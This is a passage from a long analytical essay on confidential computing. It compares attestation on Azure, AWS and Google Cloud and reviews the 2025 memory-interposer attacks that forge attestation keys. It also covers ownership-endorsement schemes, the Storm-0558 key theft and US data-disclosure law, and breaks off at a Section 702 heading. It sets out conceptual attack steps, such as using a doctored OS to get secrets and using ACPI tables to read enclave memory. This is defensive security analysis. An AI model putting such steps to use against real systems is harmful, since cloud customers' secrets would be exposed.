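Eisoldt and colleagues treated the cloud provider as an attacker that controls the hypervisor and all other software outside the enclave, and wants to read or alter what runs inside. Their other assumptions favoured the technology. They assumed that AMD's and Intel's designs worked perfectly, ignored indirect leaks such as timing, and didn't count the provider's ability to switch a product off against it. Any remaining trust in the provider would therefore come from how the provider had assembled the product.

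For each product, they asked which key signs the evidence and whether a customer can tell its own machine from an impostor. They also asked what the measurements cover, whether a customer can reproduce them, and which components the customer has to trust.

They used these questions to compare five products on Azure, AWS and Google Cloud. They left out Google's Confidential Space because it ran on AMD's older SEV, which does not protect memory against tampering, and its evidence came only from a virtual security chip that Google manages. The comparison therefore excludes the clean room in the bank example.

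| Product | What a customer could check independently | What the customer had to accept from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Azure confidential virtual machine (AMD) | Very little, since the chip's report could be an old one | The firmware, the virtual security chip and the layer that runs it |
| Azure confidential containers (AMD) | That the chip is genuine, and which policy the customer set | The operating system and the agent that enforces the policy |
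| AWS confidential virtual machine (AMD) | That the chip is genuine, and which firmware it started | The operating system, after AWS's tools have modified it |
| Google confidential virtual machine (AMD) | That the chip is genuine | The firmware, and any evidence about the operating system |
| Google confidential virtual machine (Intel) | That the chip is genuine | The firmware, which also records the evidence about the operating system |

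None of the five let a customer check the whole trusted computing base. Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, had reached much the same result in March 2024 by renting AMD machines on the three clouds and trying to attest them. They scored each cloud by how much a customer can verify. Level 1 covers whether the enclave hardware is genuine and up to date, level 2 adds the firmware, level 3 adds the kernel (the core of the operating system), and level 4 adds everything else, including the applications. A customer who accepts the provider's evidence can reach level 4 on all three clouds, but one who accepts nothing from the provider could reach only level 2 on AWS, level 1 on Google and level 0 on Azure.

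### Why a matching hash is not enough

Much of the problem is unpublished code. Suppose Google announces that version 7 of its firmware has a hash beginning 4f2a, and a customer finds the same hash in an attestation report. The customer knows that the machine started with version 7. But if version 7 contains a routine that copies decryption keys whenever a particular customer's program starts, the hash will still match, because the routine is part of version 7.

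The comparison is still worth making because an intruder who swaps in different firmware changes the hash. If customers also compare the hashes they receive with each other, Google can't secretly give one of them a different version. But customers can't tell from the hash whether the version they all receive is malicious.

Publishing the source code helps only if someone can connect it to the running binary. If a customer compiles the source and gets a different hash, the cause could be a backdoor or a harmless compiler quirk. A reproducible build removes this doubt. Glaze argues that reproducible builds are hard to maintain over a project's lifetime, since each update to a compiler or library can bring the differences back.

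Glaze's preferred alternative is an attested build, in which the provider compiles the code inside an enclave that signs a statement that this source and this compiler produced this binary. Customers no longer need to repeat the compilation, but they need a reason to trust the enclave. If it runs on the same provider's unpublished firmware, the argument is circular. Running the build on an outside host could avoid this problem.

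### Azure: Microsoft's software in the middle

On an Azure confidential virtual machine, Microsoft software called a paravisor sits inside the enclave, between the customer's operating system and the AMD chip. It helps ordinary operating systems run there and also runs the virtual security chip.

The paravisor requests an attestation report from the AMD chip once, when the machine starts, and stores it. Normally, a customer sends a random number and the chip includes it in the signed report, which proves that the report is new. An Azure customer gets the stored copy, which lacks that number. Scopelliti and colleagues installed a kernel built from AMD's own code and still could not reach the chip. They gave Azure level 0 because a customer cannot rule out a replay of an old report from a different machine.

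AMD's signature also doesn't directly cover the customer's own operating system. According to Microsoft, the hardware report contains the measurement of the "Microsoft-built guest paravisor". Evidence about the customer's operating system comes from the virtual security chip, whose signing key Azure certifies. The AMD report includes that key, which connects the two pieces of evidence. AMD therefore vouches for the identity of Microsoft's software, and that software produces the evidence about everything the customer installed.

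Customers can leave the checking to Microsoft's verifier, Azure Attestation. It runs in an Intel SGX enclave and supplies an attestation report about itself, so in principle customers can check the verifier before relying on it. Google's verifier would be better if it did the same. However, Eisoldt and colleagues found that Azure Attestation's code was closed, so customers could only compare the verifier's measurement with a value that Microsoft supplied. Microsoft lets government customers read the source code. They could look for a backdoor, but they would also have to rebuild the running version to be sure that they had read the right code.

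Azure's container product is more relevant to clean rooms, because Russinovich's slides show Azure Confidential Clean Rooms running on it. Here the program can get a fresh report directly from the AMD chip. The customer writes a policy listing the permitted container layers, commands and settings, and the report includes a hash of that policy. Two banks could therefore confirm that their agreed policy was in place. But a Microsoft agent inside the enclave has to enforce the policy, and in March 2025 Eisoldt and colleagues could not verify the agent because its source was closed.

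### AWS: good firmware, then a gap

AWS did best on firmware. It publishes the source code, the build is reproducible, and Scopelliti and colleagues confirmed that the AMD report contained the right measurement. But that measurement covers only the firmware, not the operating system on the customer's disk image. AWS's tools modify that image before launch, and the customer cannot export the modified version to see what changed.

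Scopelliti and colleagues describe an attack that uses such a gap:

1. The attacker starts the genuine firmware in a genuine AMD enclave, but has it load a doctored operating system.

2. The doctored system asks the chip for an attestation report and attaches a public key that belongs to the attacker.

3. The customer checks the report. AMD's signature is valid and the firmware hash is correct.

4. The customer encrypts its secrets with the attached key and sends them. The attacker decrypts them on an ordinary computer, outside any enclave.

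In practice, a customer who checks only the firmware is about as exposed as one who checks nothing. AWS's open firmware is a strong basis for attestation, but no further check builds on it. It is still useful because later checks would need reliable firmware to depend on.

### Google: closed firmware

Google let customers get fresh reports directly from the chip, which Azure did not allow on its ordinary virtual machines. But Google kept the firmware's source code closed, so customers could compare the firmware's measurement only with Google's own reference value.

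On Intel machines, this weakness extends to the measurements of later startup stages. Intel's TDX has spare registers in which the firmware records a hash of each later stage, including the kernel. Eisoldt and colleagues found that this made Google's Intel product the only one of the five whose startup measurements could identify a particular customer's machine. However, Google's firmware records the hashes, so if it recorded the expected hash and loaded something else, the signed report would still look correct.

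Google Cloud's description of Confidential Space is consistent with this. It calls the guest firmware "a trusted part of Google Cloud" and puts supply-chain attacks on the firmware, bootloader, kernel and container runtime outside its scope. In such an attack, someone tampers with software before the customer receives it, for instance on the computers where Google compiles it. A bank that reads only the product's promise to isolate its data could easily miss these limits, but the document does not claim that customers can detect malicious Google firmware.

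### What has changed since the study

All three providers have since made more of their software visible. AWS made the largest change in September 2025, when it introduced attestable machine images. An image is the bundle of files from which a virtual machine starts. According to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, the customer now gets a hash of the image's entire contents, including the applications. When the machine starts, AWS's virtual security chip, NitroTPM, hashes the first program to load. That program contains the hashes of whatever it may load next, so one value can cover all the software loaded afterward. AWS's key service can then refuse to release a key unless the measurements match the customer's policy.

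NitroTPM attestation covers the software above the firmware, but the evidence comes from AWS. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that the Nitro hypervisor signs the measurements, and the hypervisor is outside the enclave and under AWS's control. The two registers for AWS's earliest boot code always contain constant values so that AWS can update the code without breaking customers' policies. Customers therefore cannot detect a change in that code from the document. On an AMD machine, a customer can check the firmware through AMD's report and the operating system through AWS's document, which only AWS vouches for.

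AWS (2025) presented the feature as a way for customers to prove that they had locked out their own administrators and users. It seems well suited to that. If Secundus Bank rented the machine, Primus could check that Secundus's staff had no access to it, but Primus would still be relying on AWS to report honestly.

Microsoft has open-sourced its paravisor as OpenHCL. Azure's first confidential virtual machines to use it, on Intel TDX, were in preview by November 2025 (simranparkhe, Microsoft, *Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs momentum*, 2025). Microsoft promises more transparency in that announcement but does not mention reproducible builds. In June 2026, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, found no way to reproduce the build and no public record connecting a running binary to the published source. Without these, a customer cannot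 show that the paravisor in the machine was built from that source.

Microsoft's public log could supply the missing record. It already covers Azure Attestation, so Microsoft would leave a trace if it changed the verifier for one customer, which is an improvement on a bare reference value. But Microsoft's list of covered services does not include the paravisor. Russinovich's 2026 slides show a reproducible build, run with confidential computing, as a step before logging. If Microsoft extended that process to the paravisor and let outsiders repeat the build, it would answer much of the criticism.

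Google now publishes its firmware binaries and signs their measurements. Researchers can reverse-engineer a binary, which is slow, but they cannot rebuild it because Google has not released the source and uses proprietary build tools.

The Ritual engineer also describes BadAML, an attack published in 2025 that bypasses the firmware. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. The tables can contain small programs, which the kernel runs. BadAML uses such a program to read and write the enclave's memory. Encryption doesn't help, because the program runs inside the enclave, where the processor decrypts memory.

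The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on AMD machines it controlled, but not on Google Cloud. According to the Ritual engineer, Google delivers the tables through an unmeasured channel and publishes no signed reference values for them. Intel's firmware design can measure the tables, but a customer who sees an unfamiliar hash has nothing official to compare it with. Google could therefore release honest, reproducible firmware and still use the tables to reach a guest's private memory. A filter in the guest kernel that blocked programs in the tables from accessing that memory might be a better defence than another list of approved hashes.

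The Ritual engineer concludes that customers of all three clouds must still trust the operator. This conclusion is more credible because Ritual uses enclaves in its own product, which gives the engineer a commercial reason to hope otherwise. The post covers AWS's Nitro Enclaves but not its attestable images, which would be unlikely to change the conclusion because AWS signs their attestation evidence too.

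Eisoldt and colleagues go further and write that, strictly speaking, the need to trust the provider makes these products superfluous. That seems too strong. On an ordinary cloud server, an administrator who controls the hypervisor can read a customer's memory. On these products, the same administrator needs a flaw or a backdoor in software that runs inside the enclave, and for some attacks the provider must have prepared it in advance. This gives real protection against a rogue employee or an intruder, but it falls well short of keeping out a provider that writes and signs the software.

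### Independent verifiers

A customer who doubts the provider's verdict can ask someone else to check the evidence. The best-known service for this is Intel Trust Authority, which Intel launched in 2023 on the principle that a machine's assessor should be separate from its supplier. According to Intel (2025), the service became free in June 2025 for customers who use enclaves on Azure, Google Cloud or IBM Cloud, but Intel was not offering support to customers of other clouds. In June 2026, Lugani and Narjala announced it as an option for Confidential Space.

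The switch changes one of the four functions.

| Function | Confidential Space with Google's verifier | Confidential Space with Intel's verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | Google | Google |
| Boot and host software | Google | Google |
| Attestation checking | Google | Intel, with firmware reference values from Google |
| Key release | Google by default; the data owner can take it over | Google by default; the data owner can take it over |

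Intel's checking is only partly independent of the cloud provider. Intel can judge for itself whether a report comes from a genuine Intel processor with current security updates. To check the firmware and the kernel, it compares their measurements with "golden" values, and it relies on Google and Microsoft for the values on their clouds. In June 2025 Intel automated the updating of these values for Google's firmware, so customers no longer have to do it themselves. As a result, if Google signs a malicious version and adds its measurements to the golden values, Intel's service will accept it.

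Scopelliti and colleagues reached the same conclusion about verification services in general. A third party can't raise the level a customer can reach without trusting the provider, because it has the same evidence and can't see the closed code either. If it instead reviewed the code under a confidentiality agreement and certified it, the customer would be trusting the reviewer. That may well be an improvement if the reviewer is competent and has no reason to side with Google.

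An outside verifier is more useful against a dishonest verdict. If Google's service issued a token for a program that had failed its checks, a key service that accepted only Intel's tokens would refuse it. This protection depends on the data owner setting it up properly, because Intel Trust Authority by default issues a signed token even when a machine fails the customer's policy, and the key service has to check which policies matched. A key service that accepted any valid Intel token could release a key to the wrong program. Since April 2024, customers have been able to request that Intel issue a token only if every policy matches, and a clean room should probably always do so.

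On an Intel machine, switching from Google's verifier to Intel's doesn't add another company to trust, because the customer already relies on Intel's root key. But Intel then both certifies the processor and judges the evidence from it. The switch still helps a bank that worries about a mistake or a rogue employee at Google, but a foreign ministry that worries about the American government would still be relying on a verifier run by a company under American law.

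The ministry could run its own verifier, since open-source tools can check raw reports from both AMD and Intel processors. It would then need to decide which firmware to accept. Glaze points out that a provider can release new firmware without warning and force machines to restart with it, as happened in 2023 after researchers found a serious flaw called BlackLotus. A customer with its own verifier would then see an unknown measurement and have to either stop work or accept firmware that nobody outside the provider had examined. Glaze proposes publishing new firmware in advance, which would give the customer time to examine it.

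Customers could avoid the surprise by supplying their own firmware. ANSSI wants providers to either allow this or make their startup software reproducible. AWS and Red Hat have designed a way for a machine to replace the cloud's firmware with a version on the customer's disk, but Glaze considers it too immature for wide use. The customer would also have to fix flaws quickly. A state or a large bank would have the resources to do this, but most companies would do it worse than Google does.

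### Stolen signing keys

An attestation verdict is only as reliable as the key that signs it. Anyone who stole Google's token-signing key could write a token stating that an approved program was running in a genuine enclave, when neither was true. The data owner's key service would check the signature, find it valid and release the decryption key. The thief would not need to attack a processor or enter a data centre.

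Microsoft lost a comparable key, which it had created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. It had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. In May and June 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558, which investigators linked to the Chinese government, used the key to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. Because of a separate flaw, business and government email systems also accepted the key, so the group could open almost any mailbox on Microsoft's hosted email service.

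In the US government's official account, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, but nine months later still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it published an explanation that it later admitted was inaccurate but did not correct until March 2024.

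The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's security team noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June 2023, and the next day saw several alerts from a custom rule that tracked access to mailboxes. The department could set up the rule only because it paid for a premium licence that included the necessary log. By the time the department noticed, the group had been inside some mailboxes for weeks, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

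This theft of login keys is good evidence that a leading cloud provider can lose one of its most important keys without noticing, although no enclave failed. Microsoft has since moved the login signing service onto confidential virtual machines, and Azure Attestation already ran in an enclave, so the same theft should now be harder.

A data owner can reduce the risk by requiring two tokens, one from Google and one from Intel, before releasing a key. A thief would then have to steal a signing key from each company. If each theft had a 1 percent chance and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.01 percent. But requiring two tokens would not protect against malicious firmware, because both verifiers use Google's reference values.

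The State Department's experience also suggests that customers should keep their own records. If Primus ran its own key service, it could log every key release and compare the log with the jobs it had agreed to. An unexplained release would reveal a forged token, although by then the thief would have the key. A log kept by Google would be less reassuring, since an intruder in Google's systems might be able to alter it.

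### What would settle the question

Whether attestation can exclude a provider's software is testable, and the providers could do most of the work of testing it. They would have to publish the source code of everything they place inside the enclave, and people with no connection to the provider would have to rebuild it and get the same hashes. The evidence would also have to trace back to the chip at every stage, through fresh reports from the processor with measurements that cover the operating system and the ACPI tables and don't depend on trusting the hypervisor.

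AWS's firmware already meets the first two conditions, so they are achievable. If a repeat of Eisoldt and colleagues' comparison found a product that met all the conditions, Russinovich's claim would be right for that product's software, at least against the attacker in their threat model. Someone would still have to review the code, and could miss flaws in it.

A staged attack would be more convincing than another reading of the documentation. Google could have its own engineers plant a harmless backdoor in a few machines out of a hundred, through the firmware or the ACPI tables, and challenge outside researchers to identify those machines using only the evidence that ordinary customers receive. The researchers would need Google's cooperation because only the host can alter what it supplies. If they found every altered machine, customers would have good reason to believe that Google could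 not tamper in those ways unnoticed, but if any altered machine passed attestation, customers would know that they were still trusting Google.

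## What someone with physical access to the machine can do

Even if outside researchers caught every altered machine in such a test, Google would still own the servers and could open them. An attestation report identifies the processor and the software, but not who has physical access to the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that an enclave separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. That separation fails if the company running the chip can undo the chip maker's protections. In autumn 2025, university researchers showed that anyone who can open the server can do this with less than $1,000 of equipment.

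### The attacks of 2025

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts enclave data before it leaves the chip, so the interposer handles only ciphertext, but all three attacks still worked.

| Attack | Enclaves broken | Memory | Equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Theft of a key that signs attestation reports |
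| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5, the newer generation | Under $1,000 | Theft of an Intel signing key, and of a program's own keys on AMD |

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The Ritual engineer's post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that the researchers obtained the signing key in under 45 minutes and that their forged reports passed Intel's verification software. They used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data in enclaves, and received the secret seed that its machines share.

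Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) describes how some of them had earlier broken AMD's attestation with about $10 of equipment and one-time access to a memory module. Intel and AMD responded with checks that run when a machine starts. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during those checks but can later corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents, according to The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace and suggests that an attacker might reach a server through data-centre maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance.

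TEE.fail, by the WireTap team, is the most worrying of the three attacks for a clean room because it works on recent confidential virtual machines. In their own summary, *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say they tested it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. The Intel machine was fully up to date and in good standing with Intel's attestation service when they stole its key. With the key, they could sign a report for any program on any computer, with no enclave involved. The Ritual engineer estimates that the attack takes about 15 minutes.

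They also passed off an attestation from an NVIDIA graphics processor in another computer as their own, which let them run AI programs without protection and still pass NVIDIA's checks. An AI company that relied on those checks alone could send its model to a machine that leaves it exposed. On AMD, they extracted signing keys from a standard cryptographic library running inside a confidential virtual machine. A new AMD feature hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it doesn't stop someone from reading the memory connection directly.

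Equipment for spying on an SGX machine's memory traffic has fallen in price from around $170,000, a figure cited by Chuang and colleagues, to about $1,000 or less. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) spied on this traffic in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, when the equipment was still expensive. Some projects that relied on enclaves argued then that only a well-funded laboratory could carry out such an attack.

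The TEE.fail attack required control of the machine's operating system as well as access to its memory slots. An outsider targeting a Google data centre would still have to get past the guards and then take over Google's software. Google already has both kinds of access, and it knows which server is running which customer's work.

### Equal contents, equal ciphertext

The attacks exploit a compromise in how server processors encrypt memory. Intel (2025) explains that, for a given key and memory address, the same contents always produce the same ciphertext. Suppose a bank's program stores a customer's fraud flag, 0 or 1, at one address. An observer will always see one of the same two ciphertexts there. Once the observer learns which one means 1, perhaps from a customer whose status is public, the encryption no longer hides the flag. Intel calls this a dictionary attack, and each 16-byte block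 of memory has its own dictionary.

The other weakness is replay. Someone who saves a block's ciphertext can put it back later, and the processor will accept the old contents as current. Signal made several machines agree on each count of PIN guesses to guard against this kind of attack.

Earlier versions of SGX for personal computers resisted both by varying the encryption each time the processor wrote to memory and by detecting replay. But Chuang and colleagues write that those versions supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, while the server design supports a terabyte. A small language model with seven billion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 7 gigabytes and would not have fitted. Customers wanted to run whole virtual machines, so the chip makers gave up the stronger protection to provide enough encrypted memory.

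Intel offers a basic mode and a stronger mode of memory protection. The stronger mode attaches a short check value to each line of memory so that the processor can detect some changes.

| Protection | Against hostile software, either mode | Against physical attack, basic mode | Against physical attack, stronger mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Detecting altered data | Yes | No | Partial |
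| Detecting replayed data | Yes | No | No |

"Partial" secrecy protects against someone who sees the ciphertext only once, such as a thief who removes a memory module, but not against someone who watches the memory while the program runs. Programmers can reduce this exposure by mixing fresh random values into sensitive data every time they write it, though Intel warns that this takes extra storage. Adding randomness once only enlarges the attacker's dictionary of ciphertexts. Few clean-room customers will rewrite their programs this way, and doing so would not stop replay.

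### The vendors' answer

Neither company disputes the results. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected and says the research does not change Intel's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. Intel told the researchers that it cannot repair the encryption in existing chips with an update, so those chips will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

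Excluding physical attacks is defensible, because both companies had done so in their technical papers years earlier and a security product need not withstand an attacker who has prolonged physical access to it. But the exclusion contradicts sales material that lists the cloud provider among those an enclave keeps out. The chip makers promise protection from the provider's software, and someone else has to guard against the provider's technicians.

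Revoking stolen keys helps only a little. TEE.fail was released with a bot that produced fake attestation reports using a genuine Intel key, and Intel added that key to its revocation list in November 2025. Verifiers would reject the fakes only if they fetched the new list, and would still accept them if they used the older copy packaged with the bot. Intel knew which key to revoke because the theft was public, but a spy would keep a theft secret.

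Guards are less useful against attacks published in 2026, which a rogue administrator can carry out without entering the data center or opening the server. *StackWarp* (2026) describes a software attack that lets a hostile host interfere with a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine, fully breaking the integrity that SEV-SNP is meant to provide. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reported using software alone to extract the root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Someone with that secret could presumably sign attestation reports that appear to come from the chip. Chip makers can often fix software flaws with updates, so these attacks are less lasting than an interposer.

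Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. An enclave's protection against physical attack therefore depends on whoever guards the building, and engineers have turned to ways of proving who that is.

### Proving whose building it is

TEE.fail created two problems: an impostor can buy a server, steal its signing key and pretend to be a protected machine anywhere in the world, and the genuine host can physically open its own servers. Nearly all the proposed fixes address the first problem.

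An impostor server is a serious problem in itself. Google publishes the firmware for its Intel confidential virtual machines, and the Ritual engineer points out that anyone could run it on a suitable server outside Google's data centres and get an attestation that looks exactly like one from inside them. Google doesn't sign a statement linking those processors to its data centres, though in June 2026 the engineer had heard that it was working on one. Azure's virtual security chip carries a Microsoft certificate that provides this link, and AWS signs every Nitro attestation itself.

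Confidential Space customers already have something similar, because Google signs the token that its verifier issues. Primus and Secundus can treat the token as Google's statement that the machine belongs to Google. If they switched to Intel's verifier for independence, they would need to make sure they still had such a statement.

Intel's proposal is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a custody endorsement that links a machine to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, specify how it works:

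1. The owner reads a unique identity number from each machine's attestation report or Intel certificate.

2. The owner, or another company acting for it, signs a statement that the machine with this number belongs to a named organisation, usually identified by its internet domain. The statement has an expiry date.

3. The customer obtains the statement separately from the attestation report, having already decided whose signatures to accept.

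4. When the machine attests, the verifier compares the two identity numbers. If they match, it gives the customer the owner's name.

5. The customer decides whether to trust that owner with the data.

The specification was still a draft in July 2026. Intel has published open-source tools for it, beginning with one that only extracted the identity numbers, as Benny_Intel announced on the company's forum in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*. The Ritual engineer expects operators to wait until Intel builds the endorsement into the attestation report, since they would otherwise have to set up a distribution system and then scrap it.

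An endorsement can also become outdated. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, and the draft has no way to revoke an individual endorsement early. If Google sold a server in the second year, the buyer could have a machine with three years of Google's endorsement left. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter validity periods and a factory reset, which gives the machine a new identity number, whenever it changes hands.

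Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes a similar scheme, TEE Anchor, that covers AMD and Arm as well as Intel. Any organisation can sign for its own machines and publish a list of those it no longer vouches for. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines. AMD's older alternative assigns each registered cloud provider its own family of signing keys, so a report shows which provider's machine produced it.

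All these schemes assume that nobody has attacked the endorsed machine. If a technician spent 15 minutes with one of Google's endorsed servers and copied its signing key, reports forged with that key would carry the server's real identity number, so the endorsement would match them too. Sakurai excludes this case and leaves physical security to the organisation that signs.

### Witnesses and security chips

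Members of the Proof of Cloud alliance, which includes several blockchain projects, visit a machine to confirm which provider controls it instead of relying on the owner's word. They also record the processor's identity number and location. If a majority of members approve, they enter the machine in a shared registry that they can add to but not rewrite. A customer can then check whether the processor in an attestation report is one the members have seen.

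According to the Ritual engineer, only these human visits were in place in June 2026. The alliance also plans a cryptographic check and continuous monitoring. Visits are slow because someone has to verify each processor. If each took half an hour, a site with 10,000 processors would need 5,000 hours. More importantly, a witness can confirm that a machine was in a guarded room during the visit, but not that nobody fitted an interposer afterwards.

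The planned cryptographic check comes from *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), which calls the method data centre execution assurance. It combines the enclave's attestation report with a second report from a Trusted Platform Module in the host machine. The cloud provider certifies the module, so the second report shows whose machine it is. Both reports contain hashes of the same startup process, and the verifier checks that they agree. An impostor who combined an attestation report from a machine in a basement with a module's report from Google's data centre would fail this check.

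Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Intel machines that they rented whole from Google Cloud. On these machines, the module also records which hypervisor is running, so a customer learns something about the host's software. The method does not yet work on AMD, whose reports lack the necessary measurements of later startup stages. Sakurai objects that the method depends on an extra chip with its own weaknesses, and that a physical module takes about half a second to produce a report.

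Rezabek and colleagues also prove mathematically that their method establishes where a program is running even if all the host's software is hostile. One premise of the proof is that the data centre is a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", which they defend by pointing to the provider's reputation. Their method therefore still depends on a trusted third party, although the paper is unusually clear about who that party is.

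| Repair | Who vouches for the machine | What the customer still has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider keys | The cloud provider, with a key from AMD | The provider guards its machines and does not attack them |
| Intel's POE, or TEE Anchor | The owner or its agent | The same, and that the endorsement is up to date |
| Proof of Cloud alliance | Witnesses from several organisations | Nobody has tampered with the machine since the visit |
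| Data centre execution assurance | The cloud provider, through the security chip | The provider has no interest in attacking its own machines |

A signed endorsement from the cloud provider is still better than unstated trust in it. If Google signs a statement that a machine belongs to it, and the machine turns up in a stranger's warehouse, the customer has proof that the statement was wrong. A bank's risk committee would also see Google's name on a document and have to decide whether to accept it. But the statement remains true if Google's own technician opens the server, because the machine still belongs to Google.

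### A firm, an ally and a rival on the same host

How much this matters depends on the customer. Suppose Primus Bank, a French ministry and a Chinese ministry all have data in the same Google building in Virginia.

Primus worries about Secundus, criminal hackers and perhaps a dishonest Google employee. Google's guards and cameras protect against all of them, and Google itself has little motive to steal from the bank. Because of the 2025 attacks, Primus must now also confirm that the machine is in Google's building before releasing a key. With that check, Primus is probably about as safe as it thought it was before the attacks.

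Whether the French ministry should use the building depends on what it wants to keep secret. The guards offer valuable protection against Russian or Chinese agents, whom the American government also wants to keep out, but they may not protect the ministry's secrets from the American government itself. The ministry could reasonably use the building for health statistics, which Washington has little reason to steal, and another location for its position in a trade dispute.

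The guards do almost nothing to protect the Chinese ministry. They would keep its inspectors away from the servers, while the people it fears might enter with staff badges. An endorsement from Google would confirm that the ministry's data was on a machine controlled by an American company on American soil, which is what worries the ministry. Equipment costing $1,000 does not deter a state, nor would $10 million if the secret were important enough.

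Witnesses would be more useful to rival states than the host's signature, since each state could send its own. The witnesses would have to stay on site, because if an attack takes 15 minutes, it could happen between annual inspections or during a short camera failure. This supports the plan by Harack and colleagues for a site that both rivals guard, with sensors that detect anyone opening a server. Joint guards would stop either state from being alone with the machine, but they would not protect against a backdoor already inside the chip.

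### What would settle the question

Rival states would not need joint guards if the hardware were secure against the site's owner. Cryptographers know how to fix much of the memory problem. Geng, Che and colleagues (2024) explain that full protection requires a counter that changes the encryption on every write, a code that reveals alterations, and a Merkle tree that detects replay. The counters and the tree slow the machine substantially, so Geng and colleagues propose a scheme with less overhead that splits each block of data into shares. *SecDDR* (2022), another research design, protects the connection between processor and memory from eavesdropping and tampering.

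Neither proposal would protect everything. *SecDDR* does not cover attacks inside a chip's packaging or hide which addresses the processor is using. Lee and colleagues used those addresses to extract confidential data from a spelling checker and a database program without breaking the encryption. Putting the memory in the same package as the processor would leave no exposed connection to tap, but De Meulemeester and Wilke note that this limits the memory's size. They describe strong memory cryptography as "Abandoned by Intel, AMD, and Arm".

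Another approach would be a sealed enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens it. It would have to distinguish an attack from a routine repair, and a site owner could practise on any number of identical enclosures. The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research effort, is working on a chip that regenerates its signing key from tiny irregularities in its own silicon instead of storing it. Probing tends to destroy those irregularities. The Ritual engineer expects that part alone to take four years.

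The first sign of progress would be a change in what chip makers promise. If Intel could write "yes" in every physical-attack column of its table for a processor with a terabyte of memory, an enclave would start to offer the protection already advertised. Customers would also want an independent test. A chip maker could give several well-funded teams sealed machines holding random secrets, let them control the room and all the host software for two years, and offer a large prize for each secret recovered.

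A single success would show that the protection does not hold against the site's owner. If every team failed, the result would be encouraging but harder to interpret, because a government laboratory that found a way in would have good reason to keep quiet rather than claim the prize.

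## What a government can order a provider or chip maker to do

A government that can give orders to the companies that built and run a machine may not need its own laboratory to get a secret out of an enclave. It might order a company to hand over data, to help break into something the company cannot read, or to stop serving a customer. American law on handing over data is fairly clear, but the law on compelled technical help is mostly untested in public. Cutting off a customer is so easy that providers have done it without a direct order.

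### Data the provider already has

The CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of a dispute over email that Microsoft stored in Ireland. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Wall, Blanco and colleagues asked the Supreme Court, on the government's behalf, whether a warrant could make an American provider disclose email it stored abroad. Congress settled the question by passing the Act before the Court ruled. Under the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2021), a provider must disclose communications and customer records within its "possession, custody, or control", even if it stores them abroad. The rule covers remote computing services, which the U.S. Code defines as providing computer storage or processing to the public, so it applies to all three big clouds.

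In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without French consent. Carniaux could not guarantee it, but said it had never happened.

The data prosecutors could get from a clean room under the CLOUD Act depends on who has the keys. By default Google has them in Confidential Space, so prosecutors with a warrant could argue that it controls the readable customer lists as well as the encrypted ones. If Primus kept its key elsewhere, Google could truthfully say that it had only ciphertext, billing records and logs. A prosecutor might reply that Google "controls" an enclave's memory because it could attack its own server. That seems a stretch, since the rule requires providers to disclose data, not to build tools to obtain it, but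 no public case has addressed this.

The FBI can't use a national security letter to read files in the cloud, though people often assume it can because the FBI doesn't need a judge's approval to send one and usually forbids the recipient to discuss it. The U.S. Code's *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records* covers records, not the contents of communications. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Requests for Information Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (2008), a Justice Department opinion, limits the letters to a customer's name, address, length of service and telephone billing records, or the equivalent for other services. A letter to Google might reveal that Secundus Bank rents an account and when it opened the account. That could matter to a ministry that wants to hide its involvement in a project, but it wouldn't expose the data.

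### Section 702

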